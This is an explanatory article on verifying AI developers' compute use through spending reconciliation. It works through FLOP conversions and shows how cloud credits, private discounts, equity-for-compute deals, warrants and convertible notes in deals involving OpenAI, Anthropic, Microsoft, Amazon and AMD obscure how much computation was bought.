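# How cloud credits, equity-for-compute deals and multi-cloud contracts hide what an AI developer ran

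## How spending is turned into an estimate of computation

Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models mostly on specialised AI chips such as Nvidia's H100. They rent many of these chips from cloud providers like Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which run data centres and charge for access. People in AI policy call the computation done on these chips "compute". Compute is expensive and spending on it leaves records, so a developer's spending may indicate how much compute it used.

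In spending reconciliation, a verifier systematically converts the developer's payments and contracts into an amount of compute and compares it with the declared workloads, meaning the training runs, research projects and customer services the developer has reported. If the money bought far more compute than those workloads needed, either something went unreported or the conversion was wrong. The idea is still uncommon. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Five included some form of compute usage reporting, but only two included financial intelligence.

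### A rule about agents

Suppose a law permits AI tools, which answer a question or draft a text when a person asks, but forbids autonomous agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and act without waiting for approval. Both may run on the same chips and even start from the same trained model. Inspectors could test the products a developer sells and would catch any agent among them, but a developer that broke the rule on purpose would presumably keep the agent in-house.

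Inspectors could also read the developer's code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts this among the methods that need little new technology, but warns that it exposes model weights and architectures, which governments may one day guard as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. A check on spending reveals much less, because the verifier sees sums and prices but not the model.

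This approach also works better for compute than for the other things an AI developer needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares compute with data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and water by how specific each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. High-end AI chips do fairly well on both. A dataset fits on a few disks, and electricity is hard to hide in bulk, but every other industry uses it too.

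### Quantity and purpose

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) separates two things that a cloud provider can find out about a customer. Workload classification identifies the type of workload, such as training a model or serving a finished one to the public, and compute accounting measures how much computation it uses. Even when nobody knows what the customer was doing, the customer's total computation sets an upper limit on what any single workload could have used.

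Other researchers have since broadened the term "compute accounting". In Scher and Thiergart's version, a data-centre operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets a verifier confirm a large part of it, and then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. (A chip-hour is one AI chip made available to a customer for one hour, whether or not it is busy.) Baker and colleagues, who note that they depart from the earlier definition, compare the sources of compute with its uses and want the declared uses to add up to nearly all of it. A spending check needs this wider sense, in which somebody measures the compute and then checks how much of it the declared uses account for. All three schemes start with chips, counted in a provider's billing system, an operator's registry or behind an electricity meter, whereas spending reconciliation starts with dollars and has to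 use a price to convert them into compute.

Even an exact match between the totals does not show what the compute was used for. A developer could declare a large research project on office software, then use exactly the declared amount of compute on a forbidden agent instead. Scher and Thiergart attribute this difficulty to the chips, on which a large training run and any other AI workload both consist of basic arithmetic.

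Workload classification can partly identify what a customer ran. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with characteristic traffic between them and little traffic to the outside. They cite classifiers that told AI workloads apart across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly generated those workloads themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high when each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A rule about agents faces a more basic problem, because the classes in this work are stages of a model's life (design, training, enhancement, deployment), and agents and tools pass through the same stages. The difference between them may lie in the training data or in the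 software around the model, and Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not check such details without looking directly at the customer's code or data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both workload classification and the verification of compute workloads among the field's unsolved problems.

A spending check can help enforce a rule about agents only indirectly. It can show that some compute has no declared use, which gives the verifier a reason to ask what it was used for. Baker and colleagues write that an ambiguous finding might lead to a request for clarification, a focused investigation or, in extreme cases, a precautionary shutdown of the chips.

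It also works only for large violations. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) caution in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that some of the most worrying uses of AI may not need exceptional amounts of compute. Further training of an existing model usually takes much less compute than training it from scratch. If further training is enough to turn a permitted tool into a forbidden agent, the extra compute could be smaller than the estimate's error. The size of that error depends on the records and the arithmetic.

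### Who holds which record

Five parties matter here. The developer runs the workloads and makes the declarations. The cloud provider sells chip time. A chip supplier, such as Nvidia, sells the hardware, usually to the provider but sometimes to the developer. An investor puts money into the developer, the provider or both. The verifier might be a regulator, a treaty inspectorate or an accredited auditor. One company can fill several roles. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that many prominent AI companies were large cloud operators or had strategic partnerships with one.

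Dealings between these parties produce four kinds of record:

- A **contract** sets the terms: which chips, how many, for how long and at what price.
- An **invoice** is the provider's demand for payment for a given period. It may itemise machine types and hours, or it may give a single sum.
- A **ledger entry** is a line in one party's own books, with an amount, a date and an accounting category such as research or cost of sales.
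- A **usage log** is the provider's technical record of which chips a customer had, when, and perhaps how hard they were working.

Contracts, invoices and ledgers can all mention chips, but usage logs count the chips in operation. A verifier who starts from a ledger entry has only a sum of money under a heading. The invoice may tie that sum to a period and a service, and the contract may give the price. Usage logs would make most of these steps unnecessary. Heim and colleagues found that providers routinely record the hardware each customer requests and the hours of use, because they bill on that basis, and that customers would find these records very hard or impossible to falsify. However, a verifier needs the provider's consent or a legal power to audit the logs, whereas some of a developer's spending may already be public.

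### From dollars to operations

The conversion takes three steps.

> chip-hours = payment ÷ price per chip-hour
>
> FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation
>
> unexplained compute = estimated total − declared total

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, in practice one multiplication or addition of two numbers. It is the usual unit for the total arithmetic in a workload, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip does that arithmetic. The factor 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves, which is always below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Avellar and Grunewald propose nearly the same multiplication for cloud providers (peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips). Where a provider cannot measure utilisation, they would accept billed chip-hours combined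 with a default value.

Take a developer that pays one provider $1 billion in cash over a year, at $2 per chip-hour. The price is a round number, though Baker and colleagues use the same one for an H100 in a rough calculation of their own. The money buys 500 million chip-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the developer has had about 57,000 chips at its disposal around the clock. Let each chip have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and let utilisation be 40%. These are ordinary assumptions: *BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting one type of language model into another, also uses 40%, with a peak of 989 × 10¹² for the H100. The year's total is then

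> 500,000,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens, would need about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose the developer declares that run, another 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for serving customers and 10²⁶ for smaller experiments. These add up to 6.5 × 10²⁶, leaving 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained, about a tenth of the total estimated from spending. For comparison, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

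Any such estimate is approximate. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ operations. With the same inputs and a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the formula above gives about 1.6 × 10²⁶.

### Why the remainder is shakier than the total

Subtracting the explained computation from the estimated total magnifies any error in that total. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites a utilisation of 38–43% for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s, which supports 40% as a default. At 38%, the total in the example falls to 6.84 × 10²⁶, with 3.4 × 10²⁵ unexplained. At 43%, it rises to 7.74 × 10²⁶, with 1.24 × 10²⁶ unexplained. Between these two cases the total grows by about 13%, while the remainder more than triples and crosses the old reporting threshold. At 36%, there is no remainder.

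Real utilisation varies far more than that. Baker and colleagues put the range at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the engineering. *BYOD* tests the formula on LLaDA, a language model that generates text by diffusion. At 40% utilisation, the formula predicts that training LLaDA took about 77,519 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of use of a GPU, the most common kind of AI chip). The reported figure was 130,000, which implies a utilisation of 23.9%. A verifier who assumed 40% would have found over 52,000 GPU-hours with no declared use, about two-fifths of the reported total, although the discrepancy is not evidence that anything was hidden.

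Baker and colleagues also consider the reverse comparison, in which the verifier converts the declared workloads into chip-hours, assuming the developer ran them efficiently, and compares the total with the chip-hours purchased. At 40% utilisation, the declared 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP account for about 451 million of the 500 million chip-hours. At 50%, which Baker and colleagues describe as commonly achieved in training, they account for only 361 million, leaving the developer to explain the other 139 million. Assuming high utilisation makes it hard for a developer to hide a project by claiming poor engineering. It also raises false alarms against developers whose engineering really is poor or whose workloads are hard to run efficiently, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier might help such developers reach the assumed efficiency.

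The estimate also depends on which operations are counted. Training proceeds in two passes, and the second needs intermediate results from the first. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and have the chips calculate them again. Scher and Thiergart warn that this recomputation makes the chips perform more operations than the workload requires. For example, a developer might honestly declare a run at 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the size of the model and its training data, when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A verifier who compared the two numbers directly could wrongly suspect the developer of hiding 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the verifier accepted such a gap as recomputation without checking, a developer that had recomputed nothing could use those 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for something else.

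The remedy is to count operations the same way in the estimate and in the developer's declaration. Baker and colleagues distinguish utilisation based only on unique operations from utilisation that also includes repeated ones, or recomputation. In the example of 1.5 × 10²⁵, chips working at 60% of their peak speed would achieve only 40% if only unique operations were counted. The 40% in the billion-dollar case also counts only unique operations, so the verifier should compare the result with declarations of unique operations and make no separate allowance for recomputation, which the lower percentage already includes. The verifier still has to know how much recomputation the developer did, because that partly determines the right percentage.

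### What the clean case takes for granted

Utilisation is a technical quantity that somebody could measure, but the billion-dollar case also rests on four assumptions about the transaction.

The calculation assumes the price is known. *BYOD* gives a September 2026 list price of $3.36 an hour for one of Amazon's single-GPU cloud machines. At that price, $1 billion buys about 298 million chip-hours, far fewer than the 500 million in the example. If the chip were different, the verifier would also have to change the peak speed. A large developer is unlikely to pay the list price, since providers grant private discounts.

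The estimate assumes that the developer pays only for what it uses. Chip-hours measure availability, and available chips can stand idle. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a metering system for a site with 80 chips of five types. It reports that billed compute in the first month came to about 33,000 of the system's own units, against a physical ceiling of 45,072. Multiplying the installed capacity by the hours in the month would have overstated the delivered compute by more than a third. In the billion-dollar case, if the chips were busy for 70% of the hours and reached 40% of peak speed while busy, the total would drop from 7.2 × 10²⁶ to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than the developer declared.

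This error is easy to make because some authors use "utilisation" for the share of time a chip is busy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), for example, divides a chip's hourly cost by utilisation in this sense to get the cost of an effective hour. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), on cloud billing for AI models' hidden reasoning, estimates that owning and hosting a GPU costs $2.40 per busy hour if it is busy 70% of the time, with a range from $1.90 at 90% to $3.40 at 50%. These figures come from modelled scenarios, not market prices. A verifier who took $2.40 for the price of an available hour would underestimate the chip-hours bought. If they then also reduced the result for idle time, they would count the idleness twice.

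The case also assumes that the company paying for the chips is the only one whose workloads ran on them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but ownership does not show who used the chips, because cloud providers run other companies' workloads on theirs.

The estimate also assumes that the developer spends all the money with one provider, at one price and on one type of chip. If so, the whole estimate could be checked against that provider's logs.

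## Credits and private discounts hide the price of computation

Private discounts can hide the price a developer pays for a chip-hour, and the developer may cover part of its bill with cloud credits instead of money. A cloud credit is a balance that the holder can spend only on one provider's services. Providers can donate credits as promotion, sell them in advance, or give them in place of cash when they invest in a developer.

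### From grant to expiry

Suppose a provider buys $1 billion of shares in a developer and pays with credits that last three years. The provider advertises an H100 at $4 an hour, but a private contract lets the developer use the credits at $1.76 an hour. The developer spends $300 million of the credits in the first year, $500 million in the second and $150 million in the third, and the remaining $50 million expires.

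Under the simplest accounting treatment, the two companies' books would look roughly like this. The real entries depend on the contract and on how each company values the shares.

| Step | Developer's accounts | Provider's accounts | Chip-hours used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of $1 billion | A prepaid asset and new shares of equal value, no cash | A shareholding and an equal obligation to supply services, no cash | None |
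| Balance after one year | $700 million of the asset remains | $700 million of the obligation remains | 170 million so far |
| Drawdown of $950 million over three years | Expenses, under research or cost of sales | Revenue, and the cost of running the chips | 540 million |
| Expiry of $50 million | A write-off of the remaining asset | Revenue for which the provider supplied nothing | None |

A verifier who divided the grant by the list price would get 250 million chip-hours, less than half the true figure, and one who looked for cash payments would find none. The developer's expenses and the provider's revenue are better evidence because they appear at about the time the developer uses the chips, but the verifier still needs the $1.76 price to convert them to chip-hours. Even then, the $50 million in expired credits would add 28 million unused chip-hours to the estimate. If the provider renewed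 the credits instead, the $50 million would stay on both companies' books, and the new contract might set a different price.

Other kinds of credit appear differently in financial records. A developer that buys credits with cash may pay long before any chip starts work. When a provider donates credits, the developer may record nothing, and the provider earns no revenue but still bears the cost of running the chips. The provider could also buy shares in the developer with cash, which the developer then uses to pay ordinary cloud bills. The chips do the same work as they would if the provider had paid for the shares in credits, and a verifier who added the investment to the bills would count the same money twice.

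Even a provider's own auditor cannot judge such arrangements from totals. Microsoft states in its annual report for the year to June 2026 that it recognises revenue when it transfers a service, at the amount it expects to receive. Its books should therefore reflect contract prices rather than the prices on its website. Its auditor, Deloitte, wrote that some customer agreements for volume licensing, which covers software as well as cloud services, required significant judgement. It mentioned free services and the pricing of products that Microsoft does not sell separately. To check Microsoft's accounting, Deloitte read the contracts for a sample of customer agreements.

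### How much a discount changes

The $1.76 in the example is $4 less 56%. The 56% discount comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. FTC staff calculated the discount from a public Google offer to customers who commit to three years, for one type of GPU machine in Iowa. The $4 is only illustrative, so $1.76 is not a price that Google charged anybody.

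If the developer uses the whole $1 billion, it gets

> at list price: $1,000,000,000 ÷ $4.00 = 250 million chip-hours
>
> at 56% off: $1,000,000,000 ÷ $1.76 ≈ 568 million chip-hours.

Spread over one year, that is about 28,500 chips running around the clock at the list price, or about 65,000 at the discounted price. With the same peak speed and 40% utilisation as in the earlier billion-dollar example, the totals are 3.6 × 10²⁶ and 8.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer in that example declared 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the list price, it seems to have declared almost twice as much computation as it could have run. At the discounted price, about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP has no declared use, more than the old US reporting threshold for a single training run. The estimate matches the declaration only if the discount is about 45%.

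An error in the assumed discount also changes the estimate more when the discount is large. Raising the assumed discount from zero to 10% adds 28 million chip-hours to the estimate, while raising it from 56% to 66% adds 167 million. Knowing only that a developer got a "steep" discount is therefore not much help in estimating its chip-hours.

The discount might not appear in the hourly price. A provider could sell $1.5 billion of credits for $1 billion in cash and let the developer spend them at the list price of $4, or about $2.67 in cash per chip-hour. The developer may also spend some of its credits on other services, such as storage, which FTC staff mention alongside training and serving models as a use of committed cloud spending. If a tenth of the $1 billion went on storage, the 568 million chip-hours would fall to 511 million.

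The provider's costs set only a rough limit on how much computation a given sum can buy. *Who Pays for Thinking?* estimates a cost of $2.40 per busy hour, which is equivalent to about $1.70 per available hour. A provider that never sold below that cost could supply at most about 590 million chip-hours for $1 billion. However, some providers design their own chips and may have lower costs. A provider that owns part of its customer may also have a reason to sell below cost, since it could make up the loss on its shares.

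### What the FTC could compel and what it published

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the commission to demand documents and written answers from companies without suspecting them of specific wrongdoing. In January 2024, it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The first demand was for every agreement behind the investment or partnership, including term sheets, schedules and side letters. Any private price would normally be in these documents.

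The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff added public information up to January 2025. The FTC combined or anonymised confidential findings and blacked out many company names, figures and passages to protect trade secrets. The staff cautioned that they had worked from a narrow set of documents and had not done a formal legal or economic analysis.

The report has one table of investments and another of the cloud spending that the developers promised in return. Together they read:

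| Partnership | Provider's investment | Developer's spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment after Amazon's latest $4 billion investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

These figures come from press reports and company statements, so they reveal little about what the orders uncovered. Not all of the money had been paid. Google's $2.55 billion includes an agreement to invest "up to" $2 billion, and Anthropic's $4 billion commitment to Amazon ran for five years, according to the press report the staff cite. The table also omits Amazon's and Google's later financing of Anthropic. A verifier could not convert "billions" into chip-hours, whatever price per chip-hour it assumed.

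The staff call the arrangement circular spending because the developer must spend a large part of the provider's investment on that provider's cloud. In their view, the provider is to a significant extent investing by supplying computation, which they suggest may reduce what it stands to lose. One provider wrote internally that if its partner could not pay, the provider could use the equipment's capacity itself or sell it to others.

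### Whether the investment sets the price

At least one of the cloud providers has said publicly that its investment was separate from the cloud contract and that different teams handled the two. The internal documents cast some doubt on this. FTC staff concluded that several respondents may see investments and spending commitments as linked, and one provider's list of strategic reasons for a partnership began with the chance to win a large cloud commitment.

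If the two deals really were separate, the cloud price would be an ordinary commercial price that a verifier could estimate from what similar customers pay. If the companies negotiated them together, the cloud price could be almost anything. For example, a provider might supply 250 million chip-hours in return for 10% of a developer. The companies could price the computation at $4 per chip-hour and call the deal a $1 billion investment, which values the developer at $10 billion. They could also price it at $1.76 and call the deal a $440 million investment, which values the developer at $4.4 billion. The provider supplies the same chip-hours and receives the same stake either way.

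The documents do not show that anyone set a price like this. A provider can invest in a company to win its cloud business and still charge it a normal price. But a verifier who saw only the billion-dollar headline could not rule out such pricing.

The staff say that some partners received discounts "significantly larger than certain publicly advertised discounts", but not which advertised discounts they mean. The same discussion cites Google's 56% discount and an industry guide that lists 6% as reasonable for a customer who commits to spend $1 million a year with Amazon. The finding therefore does not establish that OpenAI or Anthropic got more than 56% off. The staff also did not examine private discounts outside the three partnerships, so they could not say whether the partners paid less than other large customers.

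In another document, a provider complained that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs at steep discounts, which drove "hoarding behavior". The published version redacts the size of the discounts. If hoarding means holding idle chips, the discounts distort the estimate in two ways. The developer has more chip-hours than its spending would buy at list price, but it uses a smaller share of them.

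Commissioner Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, which Commissioner Andrew Ferguson joined, noted that some of the FTC report's analysis rested on public reporting. She dissented from the chapter on possible effects of the partnerships, which contains the passage about hoarding. She did not formally dissent from an earlier chapter that covers the spending commitments and partner discounts, though she wrote that she did not agree with everything in the report.

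In a blog post published with the report, FTC staff listed the effects of cloud credits and committed spending among the questions for future work.

### Microsoft's investment in OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. In 2020, Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, which it called one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed machines in the world. Because the machine was reserved for one customer, it had no obvious list price. The companies extended the partnership in 2023.

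GeekWire's *Microsoft's financial disclosures show how OpenAI is fueling growth* reported the first official figure for Microsoft's whole investment in OpenAI. Microsoft disclosed "total funding commitments of $13 billion" in its accounts for the quarter to September 2024. FTC staff treated this as money already invested and added $750 million that Microsoft had reportedly invested that October, to reach $13.75 billion.

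But Microsoft had not paid the full amount. According to the newsletter Deep Quarry, it first reported its funding separately from its commitment a year later, when it said it had funded $11.6 billion of the $13 billion by the end of September 2025. So even if the reported $750 million was on top of the $13 billion, the FTC's figure was at least $1.4 billion more than OpenAI had received. Microsoft still reports a total commitment of $13 billion and does not explain in that passage how the $750 million fits in.

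The funded amount has grown slowly since then. It was $11.7 billion at the end of December 2025, according to Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's quarterly accounts, and $11.8 billion at the end of March 2026, according to a blog post on Bubbles. Microsoft's annual report puts it at $11.9 billion at the end of June 2026, which leaves $1.1 billion unfunded.

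Microsoft's annual report gives a single figure for funding, and neither it nor the FTC's table divides the funding between credits and cash. "Funded" could also mean that Microsoft transferred cash, that it granted credits, or that OpenAI used them. If all $11.9 billion consisted of credits that OpenAI had already used, it would represent an enormous amount of computation, spread over seven years and several generations of chips. The same sum in unused credits would represent no computation so far. Neither document gives the hourly price that OpenAI paid.

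Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to its annual report. Its funding of OpenAI rose by only about $0.3 billion in the last nine months of that year, so new funding of any kind in those months could have covered only a small part of OpenAI's purchases. OpenAI may still have been using older credits.

The $24.1 billion includes a share of OpenAI's revenue that OpenAI passes on to Microsoft, as well as charges for computation. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* reported that much of the total was OpenAI's compute bill, but "much" could mean a wide range of shares. The total also differs from what OpenAI paid in cash that year, because OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June. Directions on Microsoft (2025) noted that OpenAI has separately committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services in the future.

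Without the investment, outsiders might not have the $24.1 billion figure either. Microsoft disclosed its revenue from OpenAI because accounting rules treat OpenAI as a related party, given Microsoft's stake of roughly 25% and the method it uses to account for that stake. OpenAI accounted for about 7% of Microsoft's revenue, and the annual report names no individual customers in its sales breakdown because none accounted for more than 10%. A year earlier, Microsoft had not classified OpenAI as a related party, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI math is still a black box*, and its accounts gave only a $4.7 billion line called "other, net", without an itemised breakdown. Microsoft has since attributed $4.8 billion of net losses in that year to its investments in OpenAI. That figure is useful to an investor, but a verifier can't convert a loss on shares into chip-hours.

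### When credits do no harm

A provider needs the same usage log to deduct hourly use from a credit balance as it does to bill in cash, so the log should contain the same chip-hours either way. In the three-year example, the log would show 540 million chip-hours, and a verifier who could read it would not need the list price or the discount.

If the log is unavailable, the contract's price schedule and a statement of the credits used would together be almost as good, provided that the statement separated chips from storage and other services. The FTC's orders show that a government can demand such contracts from both the cloud provider and the AI developer, although the commission wanted them to study competition and did not publish the prices.

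Small credits also add little error to an estimate of computation. A developer with $10 million of donated credits could buy about 5.7 million chip-hours at $1.76 each. That is about 1% of the 500 million chip-hours in the earlier billion-dollar example, far less than the uncertainty in utilisation.

A log is harder to rely on when the provider that keeps it also owns part of the developer. Heim and colleagues found that customers would struggle to falsify a provider's records, but that does not rule out falsification by the provider. A verifier who has the log doesn't need the price to estimate the computation, but can use the price to check the log. At $1.76 per chip-hour, the $950 million of credits that the developer drew down should correspond to about 540 million chip-hours. If the log showed only 400 million, that would account for about $704 million, and the verifier could ask what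 the other $246 million had paid for.

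## Shares, loans and offsetting debts separate payment from purchase

A used cloud credit corresponds to something the provider supplied, but a share purchase or loan may not. A cloud provider or chip supplier may buy shares in a developer or lend it money in one year and sell it computation in another, and the two companies may settle part of the bill without cash. The cash that passes between them can then be much larger or smaller than the price of the computation.

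These deals take four main forms:

- A provider buys shares in the developer for cash, and the developer buys capacity from the provider for cash.
- A chip supplier gives its customer warrants, which are rights to buy the supplier's shares at a fixed price. The customer pays cash for chips and gets part of the value back in shares.
- A provider lends money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Cash moves at the start and may never move back.
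- An investor promises money but releases it only when computing capacity reaches agreed milestones.

Anthropic's deals are unusually well documented. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, the company had to file a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing became public on 26 October, with many of the contracts attached.

### Cash for shares, cash for chips

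Suppose a provider pays $1 billion for new shares in a developer, which then buys $300 million of chip time from the provider in each of the next two years. Only that $600 million pays for computation. The size of the investment is a poor guide to how much computation the developer bought, because the developer could also have spent the money on salaries or left it in the bank.

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to a passage of the S-1 quoted by the newsletter thezvi. It could pay its large compute bills from revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* gives $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, against $16.3 billion of revenue. A verifier who converted the money raised into chip-hours would therefore mostly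 be counting money that Anthropic had not spent.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers have bought its shares. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the S-1 that Google bought about $10.0 billion of non-voting shares under a March 2026 agreement, and Amazon about $5.0 billion under an April agreement. Nvidia committed $10 billion and Microsoft $5 billion in late 2025, according to Fortune (2026), though the companies' announcement said "up to" for both amounts. The chip designer AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares and to supply capacity that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the final version of its preliminary prospectus, describes the holders of the company's non-voting shares as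 "primarily strategic business partners".

OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Amazon. In February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at first and the rest subject to conditions. At the same time, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon.

The circular spending that FTC staff described can also pass through a third company. Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips and rents them to AI developers, so money that Nvidia invests in Anthropic may return to Nvidia through Microsoft. A verifier who looked only at payments between Anthropic and Nvidia would find the investment but no evidence of the computation.

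Even the totals invested are uncertain. Mint's *Explained* puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic since 2023 at $13 billion, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives $18 billion, citing Amazon's quarterly report. The $5 billion difference matches an option to invest more, which Cape Fear Advisors also found in Amazon's quarterly accounts (*Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Amazon may have used the option between the two counts, or the higher figure may include it by mistake.

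### Warrants and the seller's revenue

In October 2025, AMD announced that OpenAI would deploy enough AMD chips to draw six gigawatts of power. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the right to buy them in stages, first when it deploys one gigawatt and then as its purchases grow to six. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, OpenAI could buy shares worth $96 billion for $1.6 million, then sell them to pay for chips.

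If OpenAI earned one of these blocks of shares, a verifier would have evidence that it had taken the required gigawatts. If OpenAI did not earn the block, the verifier would learn little, because AMD's share price might be too low.

Warrants also change the revenue the chip supplier reports. Under the US accounting rule on consideration payable to a customer, a seller must treat anything of value it gives a customer as a reduction in price, unless the customer supplies something distinct in return. A supplier that sells $10 billion of chips and gives the buyer $1.5 billion of warrants therefore reports $8.5 billion of revenue.

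If the supplier instead pays $1.5 billion for shares in the buyer that are worth $1.5 billion, its revenue stays at $10 billion because it has received full value for its money. If the shares were worth only $1.2 billion, the extra $300 million would count as a price cut, reducing revenue to $9.7 billion.

| What the supplier does | Chips at full price | Supplier's revenue | Buyer's net cash payment |
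|---|---|---|---|
| Gives warrants worth $1.5 billion | $10 billion | $8.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Buys the buyer's shares for $1.5 billion, their fair value | $10 billion | $10 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Cuts the price by $1.5 billion | $10 billion | $8.5 billion | $8.5 billion |

The same chips can appear as $8.5 billion or $10 billion, depending on the deal and on which record the verifier has. At an illustrative full price of $25,000 per chip, $10 billion buys 400,000 chips. A verifier who divided $8.5 billion of revenue by $25,000 would count only 340,000. The 60,000 chips left out could supply about 526 million chip-hours in a year, more than the total in the earlier billion-dollar example.

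To avoid this error, the verifier must match the price to the total, using the price after the warrants (here $21,250 per chip) for revenue after the warrants and the full price for cash paid. The same applies to the buyer's books, because a buyer normally records warrants from a supplier as a reduction in the cost of what it bought.

The lower figure may also differ from the chips' real cost, because the supplier normally fixes the warrants' value on the day it grants them. If the supplier's share price then tripled, warrants with an exercise price of almost nothing would be worth about $4.5 billion to the buyer, but the supplier would still subtract only $1.5 billion from revenue.

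Developers may issue warrants too. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's prospectus with its business partners' filings. It links Anthropic to a lessor that holds a warrant worth $1,128 million, although the lessor does not name the issuer and Anthropic does not name the lessor. If a developer paid part of its rent in warrants, a search of its bank payments would miss that part.

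### Loans that turn into shares

Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Zinner reports that $6.2 billion of these notes remain. They carry no interest, and Anthropic and Amazon meant them to convert into shares. Converting the rest, however, would have taken Amazon above its 12% ownership limit. Google's limit is 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own limit, and under the newer agreements, any funding that a limit prevents from becoming shares stays in interest-free notes.

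Whether Amazon's money appears in Anthropic's accounts as shares or as debt may therefore depend on how much of the company Amazon already owns. If Amazon had reached its ownership limit, a verifier who saw Anthropic's debt to Amazon grow could mistake a new investment for unpaid cloud bills.

Amazon did not waive its 12% limit when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic's stock after the sale, or 23.8% if it converted all its notes. Shares are presumably counted differently for the 12% limit. Amazon still held unconverted notes in early December, according to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares*.

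When a lender converts a note into shares, the developer's debt disappears without a payment. The companies also move no cash when they revalue the notes, yet revaluation has produced some of the largest numbers in Anthropic's accounts. The notes give Amazon a claim on shares, so they gain value as Anthropic does. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion at the end of September 2026 and recorded a charge of $94.3 billion for their increase in value over nine months.

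At $2 per chip-hour, $130.5 billion would buy about 65 billion chip-hours, enough to run 7.4 million chips for a year. That is more than a third of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Amazon lent only a small fraction of the $130.5 billion, and the increase in value paid for no computation.

### Money that waits for milestones

Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in installments of $5 billion. Zinner and Mint report that each installment becomes available when Anthropic meets a milestone for computing capacity. Cape Fear Advisors describe the milestones as deliveries that Amazon must make. Either way, the release of an installment would suggest that a certain amount of capacity existed.

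The $5 billion is the size of the loan, though, not the price of that capacity. If a milestone stood for 200,000 chips, the release would imply at most 1.75 billion chip-hours a year. A verifier who divided $5 billion by $2 per chip-hour would wrongly get 2.5 billion.

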